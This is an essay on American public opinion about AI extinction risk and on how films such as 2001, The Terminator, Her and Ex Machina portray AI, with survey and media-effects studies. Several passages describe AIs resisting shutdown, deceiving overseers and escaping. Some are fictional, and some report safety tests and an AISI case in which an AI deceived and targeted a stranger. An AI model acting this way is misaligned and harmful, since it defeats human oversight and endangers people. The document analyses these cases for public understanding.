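In 2023 a large group of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The organisation then asked a new sample whether they agreed and why, and sorted the explanations of the about 340 people who disagreed into one or more categories each.

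| Reason for disagreeing | Share | Link of the argument it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | None |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | None in particular |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | AI becomes far more capable |
| AI will stay under human control | 9% | People fail to stop it |
| AI brings benefits | 9% | None |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | AI becomes far more capable |
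| The fear is science fiction | 3% | None |
| AI has no body | Under 1% | AI becomes far more capable |

Most of these reasons don't address the argument. Many of these people thought climate change was more urgent, but someone could believe that and still accept every step of the argument. The statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war encouraged such answers. Younger people were much more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% versus 28%).

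Those who said "not yet" often thought the risk need not be a priority simply because present systems are harmless. That reasoning holds only if people will have enough warning of a dangerous system, and enough time after the warning to deal with it. Few who reasoned this way explained why they expected that.

Some of the people who trusted in human control thought an AI can do only what its programmers tell it to do. This belief about how the software works matches the answer of the third of Americans who told Searchlight that programmers write the rules for a chatbot's writing. On that view, an AI could have unintended goals only if a programmer made a mistake, and a programmer could correct it. Others trusted in regulation, which is a judgement about governments and could be right or wrong regardless of what they know about machine learning.

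The reasoning most like a film's came from people who said AI can't cause extinction, typically because it has no sentience or emotions. Like the scientist in the ruined laboratory, they assume that a machine has to become sentient before it can be dangerous. Unlike the scientist, they believe this hasn't happened, so they feel safe. Very few people explicitly mentioned science fiction, and some of those did so only to explain why other people worry.

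The recurring reasons don't include unintended goals or instrumental convergence, the two middle links in the argument. Critics such as Thorstad attack the argument at those links, but ordinary sceptics evidently reject the conclusion without having come across them.

People who agreed with the statement may not have heard the case for it either. Rethink Priorities didn't sort their explanations, because many just repeated that AI was risky. This is weak evidence that they didn't know the case, since nobody had asked them how AI could end humanity and people don't write much in a survey's comment box. They may also invent reasons afterwards for an opinion they formed in some other way. The answers date from 2023, before most people had a chance to see an AI agent at work.

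Later research suggests that loss of control is the part of the case people know best. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the fears and hopes of 330 Americans with the views of 100 influential people in AI, taken from interviews in *Time* magazine. The public feared AI getting out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulation. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told Wiblin in an interview that Americans see AI as fundamentally uncontrollable.

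People can conclude that humans might lose control of AI without knowing the reasoning that leads researchers there. A South Korean software engineer quoted in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a study of people who use Claude, said, "Humanity has never dealt with something smarter than itself." This remark covers capability and hints at the outcome, but it doesn't explain why something smarter would do anything people needed to stop. Without that explanation, the researchers' argument is hard to tell apart from a film about a robot uprising. Most of the machine learning experts Field surveyed couldn't have supplied the explanation either.

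### How capable do people expect AI to become?

Many people seem to doubt the first link, at least when pollsters ask about particular tasks. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how AI compares with professionals at 22 tasks now and how it will compare in ten years. For scientific research, 26% said AI is better now and 28% said it will be better in ten years. For running a business, the figures were 12% and 14%. The largest increase for any task was nine percentage points, for diagnosing medical conditions. For translation, slightly fewer people said AI will be better in ten years than said it is better now.

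Yet two-thirds of Americans told Bryson Gillette, the Future of Life Institute's pollsters, that superhuman AI will be developed, which the pollsters defined as AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Some respondents presumably expected it to take more than ten years, which would make the two results compatible. It is also easier to agree that superhuman AI will arrive someday than to picture an AI doing a surgeon's work in 2036.

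People who build AI expect much faster progress than the public does. In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of the company's staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff, but only 39% of the public, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers thought this about their own jobs.

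The public and the staff held similar views of what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also predicted higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So members of the public who shared the staff's forecast tended to draw the same conclusion from it. The same might be true of extinction, but this comparison covered only capabilities and jobs.

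The staff's forecast may not be the better one. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in that progress. But the staff also spend their days using AI, and people whose work it has already changed a lot have reason to expect more change. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said that tasks suited to AI take them a quarter of the usual time or less.

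### Do people who know more worry more?

The Future of Life Institute's poll seems to show that they do. Bryson Gillette gave its high, moderate and low scorers possible reasons for and against developing superhuman AI. Here is the share in each group who called a reason good:

| Reason | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against: potential extinction of humanity | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Against: AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
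| Against: power concentrated in AI's creators | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| For: solving all major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| For: ending disease, ageing and death | 55% | 60% | 55% |

None of this measures how likely people think extinction is. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely could still call it a good reason not to build something. The 23% of all respondents who called it a bad reason may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, or misread the question.

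The test's items on deception and shutdown could have produced part of the pattern. Suppose two people each get 11 of the other 14 items right, but only one has read about AI risk and gets these two right as well. That person scores 13 and lands in the high group, while the other scores 11 and lands in the moderate group. The high group will then contain more people who have read warnings about AI, even if they understand how it works no better than people in the moderate group do. Worry might also raise scores directly, because a frightened person who isn't sure whether AI can deceive people may be more likely to guess that it can.

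Carelessness could also produce this pattern. People who click through a survey without reading it will score poorly on a test and give haphazard opinions. The low scorers' opinions look somewhat haphazard. Between 48% and 52% of them called each of the six risks of superhuman AI a good reason to hold back, whether the risk was extinction or a change in society's values. Only 68% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, a less powerful kind, compared with 91% of the high scorers. Fear of AI can hardly explain that gap. But carelessness can't explain everything, since the groups barely differed on ending disease, ageing and death.

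The groups also differed in age and schooling. Of the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had been to college, while 78% of the low scorers had not. High scorers also thought more often about AI's long-term effects, so worry may have led them to read about AI, rather than reading about it making them worried. Bryson Gillette could test some of these explanations by rescoring everyone without the items on deception and shutdown, then comparing people of the same age and education.

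The pattern is different when people rate their own knowledge. Among those who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, as did 52% of people working in AI and machine learning. Support among low scorers was close to those levels, at 39%. Supporting development doesn't rule out fear, however. In the YouGov poll from the end of 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults.

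Age may also explain some of that. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also about twice as likely to name AI as a probable cause of extinction (21% against 11%). In the 2026 poll about "a technology", people who had ever worked in tech were about as likely to be concerned as everyone surveyed (43% against 41%). Anthropic found that people who use AI every day, both at work and at home, worried less than the public about every harm on its list, and suggested that early adopters are simply more optimistic.

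## How do feature films depict AI, and where are they wrong?

AI characters appear in nearly 15% of mainstream films made this decade, and about half of them are villains, according to *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* from the data blog Stat Significant. The blogger trained a model to sort more than 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries and found that the share of villains has stayed near half for seventy years. That share may be too high, because the blog gives no error rate for the model and a plot summary is more likely to mention a murderous robot than a helpful one in the background. *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, in The Conversation, describes its author's separate study of more than 50 films. The study found that the fear of AI rebelling has been just as constant, while the setting has changed from the cold war and the space race to video games and then the internet.

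A film can be right or wrong about AI whether its AI is a villain or a lovable robot, so researchers have also tried to sort the portrayals into types. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) used software to group passages from the synopses of 113 films by similar vocabulary. The largest group, 27% of the classified text, had words like "gun", "shoot" and "truck" and came mainly from the Terminator films. The next, at 22%, had "ship", "rebel" and "battle" and came mainly from Star Wars, where the robots help the heroes. The method seems better at detecting genres than ideas about AI. The sample also includes *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking that has no AI character.

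### Four kinds of fictional AI

The most careful attempt to sort fictional AIs covers mostly books. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with seven experts from Japan's association of science fiction writers, six of them critics. The experts chose 115 AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. They looked for AIs that had made an impact on society or had unusual features, and they spread their choices across periods and media. Two experts then scored the AIs from 0 to 1 on features such as consciousness and language, and their scores agreed closely. Software grouped the AIs with similar scores into four types:

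| Type | Number | Consciousness | Language | Network connection | Human shape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.89 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.06 | HAL 9000 in *2001* |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.43 | Skynet in *The Terminator* |
| Machine | 18 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | The robot in "The Mechanical Mice" |

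The three types of fictional AI that talk well all average above 0.8 for consciousness, while the type with almost no consciousness can hardly speak. There are exceptions, but fiction evidently has few systems that write fluently and probably feel nothing, which is how the typical AI researcher sees a chatbot. The public also tends to link fluency with consciousness, as its views on AI therapists and judges suggest.

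Today's language models most resemble the infrastructure type, which is also the newest, with no example older than 1970. Only seven of the 115 AIs first appeared in films, compared with 93 in novels, and 55 of the 115 come from Japan. The prominence of the human type (40%) partly reflects which AIs seven Japanese experts chose to list.

Human bodies are common in Western films as well. *Position* (2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about AI, cites an earlier count in which 74 of 108 AI robots in top-rated science fiction films had a human shape. The count covered only robots, so the share is probably lower for AI in general. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* summarizes four workshops that the society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2017 and 2018. The more than 150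 participants, including academics, journalists and officials, thought English-language stories about AI focused on human bodies, often exaggeratedly male or female ones, and swung between utopia and disaster. Japanese fiction more often makes the AI a friend or a tool. Participants also heard about an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

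### Who makes the machines

For *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues examined 1,413 high-earning or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020 and found AI in 142 of them. Of those, 86 showed or mentioned someone who had made the AI, for a total of 116 makers. Nine of the makers (8%) were female, including an alien and an emoji, while women hold about 22% of AI jobs worldwide. The earliest of the nine is Frau Farbissina in the first Austin Powers film, from 1997.

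Thirty-eight of the AI makers, a third of the total, were portrayed as geniuses, and 37 of them were male. A typical example is Tony Stark of the Iron Man films, who solves time travel in one night. In 19 films, a man builds a humanlike AI to fulfill a personal wish, such as replacing a person he has lost.

A corporation, rather than a solitary inventor, makes the AI in 32 of the 86 films, and in ten of those no individual scientist is in charge. These depictions are fairly close to how companies build AI now, with large teams and a lot of money. The films that people remember are less accurate in this respect.

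### Six films and the four tests

All six films are fiction, so the test of facts is easy for them to pass. The lack of a real HAL in 2001 shouldn't count against Stanley Kubrick's 2001: A Space Odyssey. The tests of mechanism, argument and evidence are harder.

In Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. After HAL makes an apparent error, astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole plan to disconnect it. HAL kills Poole and three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," HAL tells Bowman, according to a University of Illinois transcript. HAL wants to stay on in order to finish its job, which is an example of instrumental convergence. Alimardani's *AI systems can easily lie and deceive us* traces the killings to a conflict between HAL's instructions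 to assist the crew and to make sure the mission succeeds. In Arthur C. Clarke's novels and the film sequel *2010*, the conflict is more direct. HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately, but mission control ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew, and killing the astronauts means it no longer has to lie to them.

Safety researchers have since written tests with much the same plot. *Claude is HAL* compares the film with one in which an AI could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Kubrick and Clarke got other things right too. In Clarke's novel, engineers grow HAL's brain by a learning procedure, and the result is too complicated for anyone to follow. When an interviewer in the film asks whether HAL has real feelings, Bowman replies that nobody can truthfully say, which is still a fair account of the evidence. Archives Hub's *Stanley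 Kubrick* reproduces part of a draft script in which a second HAL tells Bowman that the first has become dangerously unreliable, an early version of using one AI to check another. The film lacks the fourth link, the permanent loss of control, because HAL is one computer on one ship and Bowman disconnects it by hand.

*The Terminator* (1984) is also closer to the research than its killer robot suggests. University of Adelaide's *The rise of the machines* (2023) sums up the premise as an AI system, Skynet, that becomes self-aware and makes war on humanity. Skynet is a military network that the United States has trusted with its defences. A soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that its operators panicked and tried to switch it off, and that it launched nuclear missiles in response. So Skynet acts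 to avoid being switched off, consistent with the third link, and people lose control because they have already given it the weapons. But the films never explain what Skynet was trying to achieve, so its will to survive seems to appear suddenly when it becomes conscious. The films also handle evidence poorly, because their main sceptic is a smug psychiatrist who the audience knows from the start is wrong.

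Samantha, in Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), is an operating system that a lonely man buys and falls in love with. She has no body, though Creepy Catalog's *What Movies Got Right (and Wrong) About AI* says Jonze cheated a little by casting Scarlett Johansson as the voice. Samantha says that her character comes from the personalities of the programmers who wrote her and that she grows through experience. The first claim would be about right if it referred to the people who wrote the training text instead of the programmers. The second doesn't fit present chatbots, whose weights usually stay fixed while they talk. Samantha also talks to thousands of other people at the same moment, which is accurate and which hardly any other film-maker attempts to show. The AIs soon outgrow their users and leave without harming anybody. To make that work, Jonze has to remove the third link, which he does in a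 single line where Samantha explains that the AIs no longer need matter to run on. Anyone who accepts instrumental convergence would otherwise expect them to want computers and electricity, and to object if people took those away.

Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) has an implausible inventor and a very good plot. Nathan, the head of a search company, builds humanlike robots alone in a house that, as Cave and colleagues note, visitors can reach only by helicopter. No one person could do this work, though training the robots on data his company has scraped illegally was a shrewd guess for 2014. Nathan invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. He has locked Ava up with Caleb as her only way out, to test whether she will use him. She feigns affection, causes power cuts so that they can talk unobserved, and escapes, leaving Nathan dead and Caleb trapped.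 Her deception is a by-product of pursuing a goal, as AISI found with Mythos 5, and she also knows that Nathan discards his old models. The film therefore contains the first three links and a small-scale version of the fourth. The Royal Society objects that a non-expert man whom Ava will attract gets to decide whether she is intelligent. That is a reasonable complaint about how films treat female robots, but choosing such a judge is also why Nathan's safety test fails.

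*M3GAN*, a horror comedy that reached most cinemas in January 2023, has the clearest case of unintended goals among the six films. A toy designer builds a robot doll and tells it to protect her orphaned niece from physical and emotional harm. The doll interprets this very broadly and starts killing, beginning with a neighbour's dog. According to Big Picture Film Club's *From Villains to Allies*, M3GAN sees herself as the girl's parent. She later accuses the designer of installing a learning model she barely understood, and that is a fair description of how AI companies work. The film drops the instruction when M3GAN announces that her main user is now herself, and from then on she is an ordinary monster that the humans have to destroy.

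The two latest Mission: Impossible films, *Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), have a villain called the Entity, an American cyberweapon that has become self-aware and escaped. It has no body and works by breaking into networks, forging voices and pictures, and recruiting people, all of which is plausible. Several governments try to capture it for themselves instead of destroying it, so the fourth link has more substance here than in any of the other five films. The Entity even needs a secure bunker for its hardware before it can start a nuclear war, but nobody gives a convincing reason why it wants a war. Stat Significant complains that the Entity has a master plan and nothing else, though its lack of charisma is perhaps realistic. The mechanism is much worse, because the heroes need the Entity's original source code, which is in a sunken submarine, and the source code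 of a system that learns would not contain what it had learned since.

### The errors that recur

Five errors come up again and again in discussions of AI films. The six films commit them unevenly:

| Film | Human body | Sudden awakening | Hatred | Lone inventor | People destroy it or switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| *The Terminator* and its first sequel | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
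| *Her* | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Ex Machina* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *M3GAN* | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Mission: Impossible | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |

Film-makers often give AI a robot body, which makes the danger look like a physical fight. Mythos 5 needed only an internet connection and some fake accounts to target a stranger, and there was no body for a hero to shoot. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, describes the AI in *The Creator* (2023) as a race of humanoid robots that becomes powerful enough to destroy Los Angeles with a nuclear weapon. One of the robots later blames the explosion on a human coding error, and they turn out to be gentler than the soldiers hunting them. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, told the film magazine Empire that all AI films get it "really, really wrong" because people make them for people and, generally, about people.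 *The Creator* fits that description well because its robots could be replaced by any persecuted human minority.

The Terminator and Mission: Impossible films show Skynet and the Entity becoming conscious. This repeats the mistake of the scientist in the ruined laboratory, and it suggests that people don't need to worry about AI until that happens.

Hatred is less common in these films than their reputation suggests. Ava does ask Nathan how it feels to have made something that hates him, but most of the other machines want to survive, to be free or to finish a task. The films' usual mistake is subtler, which is to treat survival as something the machine simply wants. Isaac Asimov, whose robot stories began around 1940, made self-preservation the third of three laws that manufacturers build into every robot, below human safety and obedience. The University of Adelaide links countless later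 films to that third law. Researchers argue that nobody has to build self-preservation in, because a machine has to keep running to finish its task, and HAL gives this reason when it talks about the mission. But HAL also says that it is afraid as Bowman disconnects it, in a scene that Bleasdale calls a murder in *Will HAL kill Hollywood?*, and viewers may well remember that fear and forget what HAL said about the mission.

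A film that blames a lone inventor for the disaster leaves out the competing companies, the colleagues who might object and the managers who overrule them. The audience therefore never learns why sensible people might go on building something they think is dangerous.

The off-switch ending undermines the argument most, because it contradicts the fourth link. In *Transcendence* (2014), a scientist dies shutting down an AI copy of her husband, and in *2001* Bowman only has to reach the right room. Switching an AI off can work, as it did for AISI. But in these films the only difficulty is reaching the switch, whereas AISI's staff could easily reach theirs but took three days to notice that they needed it. Shutting down an AI that had copied its weights to other computers would also take more than reaching a single room.

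### Two opposite complaints

The Royal Society warns that too much attention to implausible AI and humanoid robots could overshadow existing problems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and unreliable digital infrastructure. These problems are harder to turn into a gripping story. In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one academic called the story of the robot as servant or killer "very common and very problematic". Interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

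Part of this complaint is out of date. The Royal Society's report described much of what stories about AI deal with as "decades if not centuries away", but within eight years AI agents were deceiving strangers on the internet. The rest still holds, because a film about Skynet doesn't cover software that wrongly rejects job applicants. It is less clear that killer robots have distracted people from such problems, since Americans told Anthropic that they worried more about job loss and misinformation than about AI going rogue.

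People who take the risk of extinction seriously tend to have the opposite worry, that films make a real danger look silly. Someone who hears that AI could kill everyone and pictures a metal skeleton with red eyes has an excuse to stop listening. The press makes this worse. According to the Royal Society, many British news outlets illustrate stories about AI safety with the Terminator. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* called the fear of robots taking over "sci-fi-inspired", but granted that it might be legitimate to some extent.

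However, there is little evidence of widespread ridicule. Very few of the sceptics surveyed by Rethink Priorities called the fear science fiction. By September 2026, the summary of an American public radio discussion in *Cineplexity* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026) described films about killer AI as feeling "more real than ever".

Critics who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction would correct a Terminator film differently. One who regards talk of extinction as hype might replace Skynet with a hiring program that rejects people unfairly. One who fears extinction would keep Skynet, take away its robots, and give it a task it was still working on when its operators tried to shut it down.

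## Do science-fiction films shape what people believe about AI?

There is little evidence that science-fiction films change what people think about AI, although critics assume they do when they complain that the films distract people from real problems or make a real danger look silly. Films have supplied images and plots that people use to talk about AI, even people who have never seen the films. But researchers have found little sign that watching more science fiction makes people more likely to expect a machine uprising, and in some studies the people who had seen the most robot films liked robots best.

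### Absorption or shorthand

Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation. A transported viewer pictures the scenes vividly, feels for the characters and stops noticing the room. This leaves less attention for questioning the plot, which may be why viewers sometimes come away with beliefs that fit the story. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) review such research in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* and add that fiction matters most when people have little other information. Until recently people had little other information about AI, because hardly anyone had used a machine that could hold a conversation.

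Stories can also pass on factual errors. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues cite experiments in which people read a story and then used its claims, including false ones, to answer a quiz about the real world. They relied on the story less when its setting was fantastical. A mistake about how AI works may therefore do less harm in a *Star Wars* film than in a drama set in an ordinary office.

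The rival view is that people know they are watching fiction and later use it as shorthand. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, trace this idea to British focus groups on new technologies, in which people mostly mentioned films to illustrate a point and seldom treated them as a source of facts. Someone who says that a plan for armed police robots is "like *The Terminator*" may mean only that arming machines is a bad idea, and the listener will understand even if neither of them has seen the film.

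If films shape beliefs mainly through transportation, or absorption in a story, people who watch more science fiction, or who get more absorbed in it, should believe more of what they see. If people mainly use films as shorthand for talking about AI, they will mention them often without expecting the events in them to happen. Both could be partly true, since a person may use one film as shorthand and believe what another shows.

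### People who have seen more robot films

The simplest way to look for an effect is to check whether people who have seen more robot films feel differently about robots. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) surveyed 287 people, asking which of 12 robot films they had seen and giving them a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. People who had seen more of the films had warmer attitudes, with a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. When the films were analysed one at a time, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, all of which have likeable robots, were detectably linked to attitudes. Having seen *The Terminator* or *2001* was not.

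Researchers at Penn State found something similar when they asked 379 people aged 60 to 86 to list up to three films with a robot in them. The more sympathy people felt for the robots they remembered, the less anxious they were about robots in general. According to Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, people who recalled more portrayals also had more positive attitudes, whatever the robots were like. The most frequently named films included both *The Terminator* and *Wall-E*. Everyone in the sample remembered at least one film, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who remembered none.

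These results don't show that films make people fond of robots, because people who are already fond of robots go to see films about them. Riek and colleagues recruited almost half their sample at a London screening of *Blade Runner* where the audience had dressed up, and they acknowledge that science-fiction fans are probably interested in technology to begin with. Still, the results suggest that killer-robot films don't frighten most of their viewers, or at least not enough to outweigh the enthusiasm that brought them to the cinema.

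### The Texas survey

In spring 2020, Nader and colleagues at the University of Texas surveyed 1,222 US residents, with quotas to match the population by age, education and gender. They asked where people got their information about AI, and 560 named entertainment, 572 the news and 475 social sources, with many people naming more than one. They also gave people a list of things AI might be able to do, and 51% ticked replacing human jobs, 19% taking over the world and 7% feeling emotion.

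People who got information from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs and carry out surveillance, but so were people who got information from the news. Part of that link may come from the survey format rather than the media, because both questions let people tick as many boxes as they liked, and people who tick many boxes on one list tend to do so on the next.

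The researchers did find differences when they compared people who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically with people who thought it doesn't. Their abstract concludes that the first group were more likely to see AIs as "potential emotional partners or apocalyptic robots". They published the counts behind this, which allow anyone to work out the percentages:

| Belief | Share among those who think screen AI is realistic | Share among those who think it is unrealistic | Ratio in the article |
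|---|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |

The article describes the first group as "nearly 4 times more likely" to imagine a relationship with an AI, but 42% is less than three times 15%. The four is a ratio of odds, and odds are the number of people who hold a belief divided by the number who don't. In the first group, 153 people could imagine such a relationship and 208 could not, so the odds were 0.74. In the second group, 23 could and 126 could not, so the odds were 0.18, about a quarter as high. Odds ratios are a legitimate measure, but for common beliefs they make the difference between groups look much larger than the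 percentages do.

The takeover row, on which the phrase "apocalyptic robots" depends, has a bigger problem. Of the 455 people who thought screen AI realistic, 108 said AI could take over the world, as did 33 of the 175 who thought it unrealistic. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect about 102 and 39. A standard chi-square test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in roughly one survey out of five. The article gives a p-value of 0.005, or one in 200. The researchers may have tested a fuller table that included people with no opinion about realism, who made up nearly half the sample, or they may have made a mistake. Either way, the published counts are not good evidence that people who find films realistic are more likely to believe in a takeover.

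The other four rows hold up when recalculated, though they don't show what caused what. Someone who can already imagine loving a machine will probably find *Her* realistic, so the two questions may measure much the same belief. People who trust films were also more optimistic about AI and less likely to think it could take jobs or spy on anyone, so the table gives little support to the idea that they are frightened of it. Nader and colleagues suggest that their answers on jobs and surveillance differ because those topics are covered in the news, while films focus more on love stories and destruction.

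People did find some films more realistic than others. The television series *Black Mirror* got the highest rating for realism, 57%, followed by *Her* with 54% and *I, Robot* with 51%, while *2001* got 44% and the Terminator films 35%. Many people thought the three highest-rated titles mixed good and bad portrayals of AI, so viewers may take ambivalence as a sign of realism. That standard differs from the tests of mechanism and argument, on which *2001* does better than *Her*.

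Before the survey, the team held focus groups with students and staff at the university and showed them clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. Only one participant called a doomsday scenario realistic, and that person thought the films showed the wrong one. The participant thought the likelier danger was an AI that is "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" and destroys the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is very close to the researchers' argument about unintended goals. The participant had watched the same clips as everyone else and responded by disagreeing with them.

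Fiction can have political effects without changing average opinion. When New York's police acquired a robot dog in 2020, it reminded many residents of "Metalhead", a *Black Mirror* episode in which similar machines hunt people. City council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the plan, and the police cancelled the contract in April 2021. They might have cancelled it anyway, but the episode gave opponents a picture people could understand immediately.

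### Following the same people for six months

A panel study, which questions the same people more than once, gives better evidence of cause and effect because researchers can see whose opinions change. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 by asking whether to develop it, fund research on it or ban it.

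The amount of science fiction people watched did not predict how their support for AI changed. People who watched it nearly every day moved an estimated 0.06 of a point further towards support than those who seldom watched it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Following technology news made more difference, at about 0.3 of a point in favour of AI, and most news coverage at the time was positive.

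In March, Brewer and colleagues had also asked what first came to mind when people thought about AI. Frequent viewers were more likely to name a fictional AI. (The article gives an odds ratio of 10.02 for this, apparently a misprint, since the coefficient printed beside it implies an odds ratio of about 1.3 for each step on a four-step viewing scale.) But frequent viewers were no more likely than others to mention dangers such as a takeover, surveillance or job losses. Thinking of fictional AIs more often without being more worried is roughly what the shorthand view would predict.

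The researchers did find that science fiction mattered in combination with other factors. Regular viewers who talked about technology nearly every day had a predicted support score of 1.77 in the second survey, against 2.65 for those who seldom talked about it. The researchers suspect this is because menacing AIs are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones. But regular viewers who also followed technology news were more supportive than news followers who didn't watch science fiction. These combined effects are small, and adding all of them to the analysis explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support.

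The panel also covered only six months, from March to September 2020. Someone who saw *Terminator 2* as a teenager in 1991 and has distrusted computers ever since would show no change over that period. The panel can rule out a large effect of recent viewing on recent changes of opinion, but it provides little evidence of how films had shaped opinion over the preceding decades.

### Does it help to call them killer robots?

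Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision. Opponents often call them "killer robots", and supporters accuse these opponents of drawing on fears from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested this accusation in an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, described on the politics website Good Authority. They varied whether the questions used the words "killer robots". They also asked everyone which science-fiction films and series they had seen, half before the questions about the weapons and half afterwards. If remembering films frightens people, those asked about films first should have been more hostile to the weapons.

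Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. Carpenter also found in an earlier survey that support for a campaign against the weapons didn't depend on whether the question called them "killer robots." When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for wanting a human to make the decision to kill.

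People who had seen many science-fiction films were the exception. They were more opposed to the weapons to start with, and even more opposed if the film questions came first. Only the second result comes from the experiment, which did not control how many films people had seen. That result appeared in only one part of the sample, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds, films may supply examples that influence people when they are reminded of them, provided they have seen enough films. The result is also compatible with the warmer attitudes among people who had seen more robot films, because people can like robots and still oppose arming them.

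Pictures may work in a similar way. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, run by some of them, that paired images of AI with short texts. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing character such as Skynet with a text about AI's dangers, and highest among those who saw friendly robots with a text about its benefits.

### Showing people a whole film

Unlike these studies, an experiment published in 2016 by Appel and colleagues had participants watch a film. They used a complete feature film, where most researchers would have used a clip or a short text. They recruited 65 students and excluded three who didn't finish and six who already knew one of the films. They randomly assigned 29 of the remaining 56 to *Robot and Frank* and 27 to *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Both are light American films from 2012, about an hour and a half long, with identical IMDb ratings. In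 the first, an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The second is about journalists who interview a man with a time machine, and has nothing to do with robots.

The students filled in three questionnaires with five-point scales straight after the film, and again in an online survey about 16 days later. One measured how clearly they thought they understood what robots could do for elderly people. Another measured how well such robots fitted their principles and sense of themselves. The third measured how willing they would be to use one, for a relative or in their own old age.

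The robot film made a large difference to clarity. Students who had seen it scored a full point higher than the others, and two weeks later the gap was still 0.97. The lasting effect is striking because few studies have followed up viewers of a whole film. But the students who saw the film were not measurably more willing to use a robot. They scored 0.16 of a point higher on willingness immediately and 0.12 higher after two weeks, differences well within what chance would produce. With only 56 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, since the margin of error on the immediate difference is about half a point either way.

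Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of robots tended to feel that robots fitted their lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. The researchers' statistical model combines these steps into a positive effect of the film on willingness. However, only the film was randomly assigned, and a student who liked the thought of a robot carer might well have scored high on all three questionnaires for that reason. The film's total effect is more reliable evidence, and it was close to zero. The researchers themselves suggest that a clearer idea of a new technology may put some people off it.

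Transportation, or absorption in the story, didn't explain the results either. The students rated how far they could picture themselves in the story and how much it moved them. Both films scored about 5.2 out of 7, and the more absorbed students did not respond more strongly to the robot film than the others. The group was too small for a strong test, but the result doesn't support the idea that films change minds by absorbing viewers.

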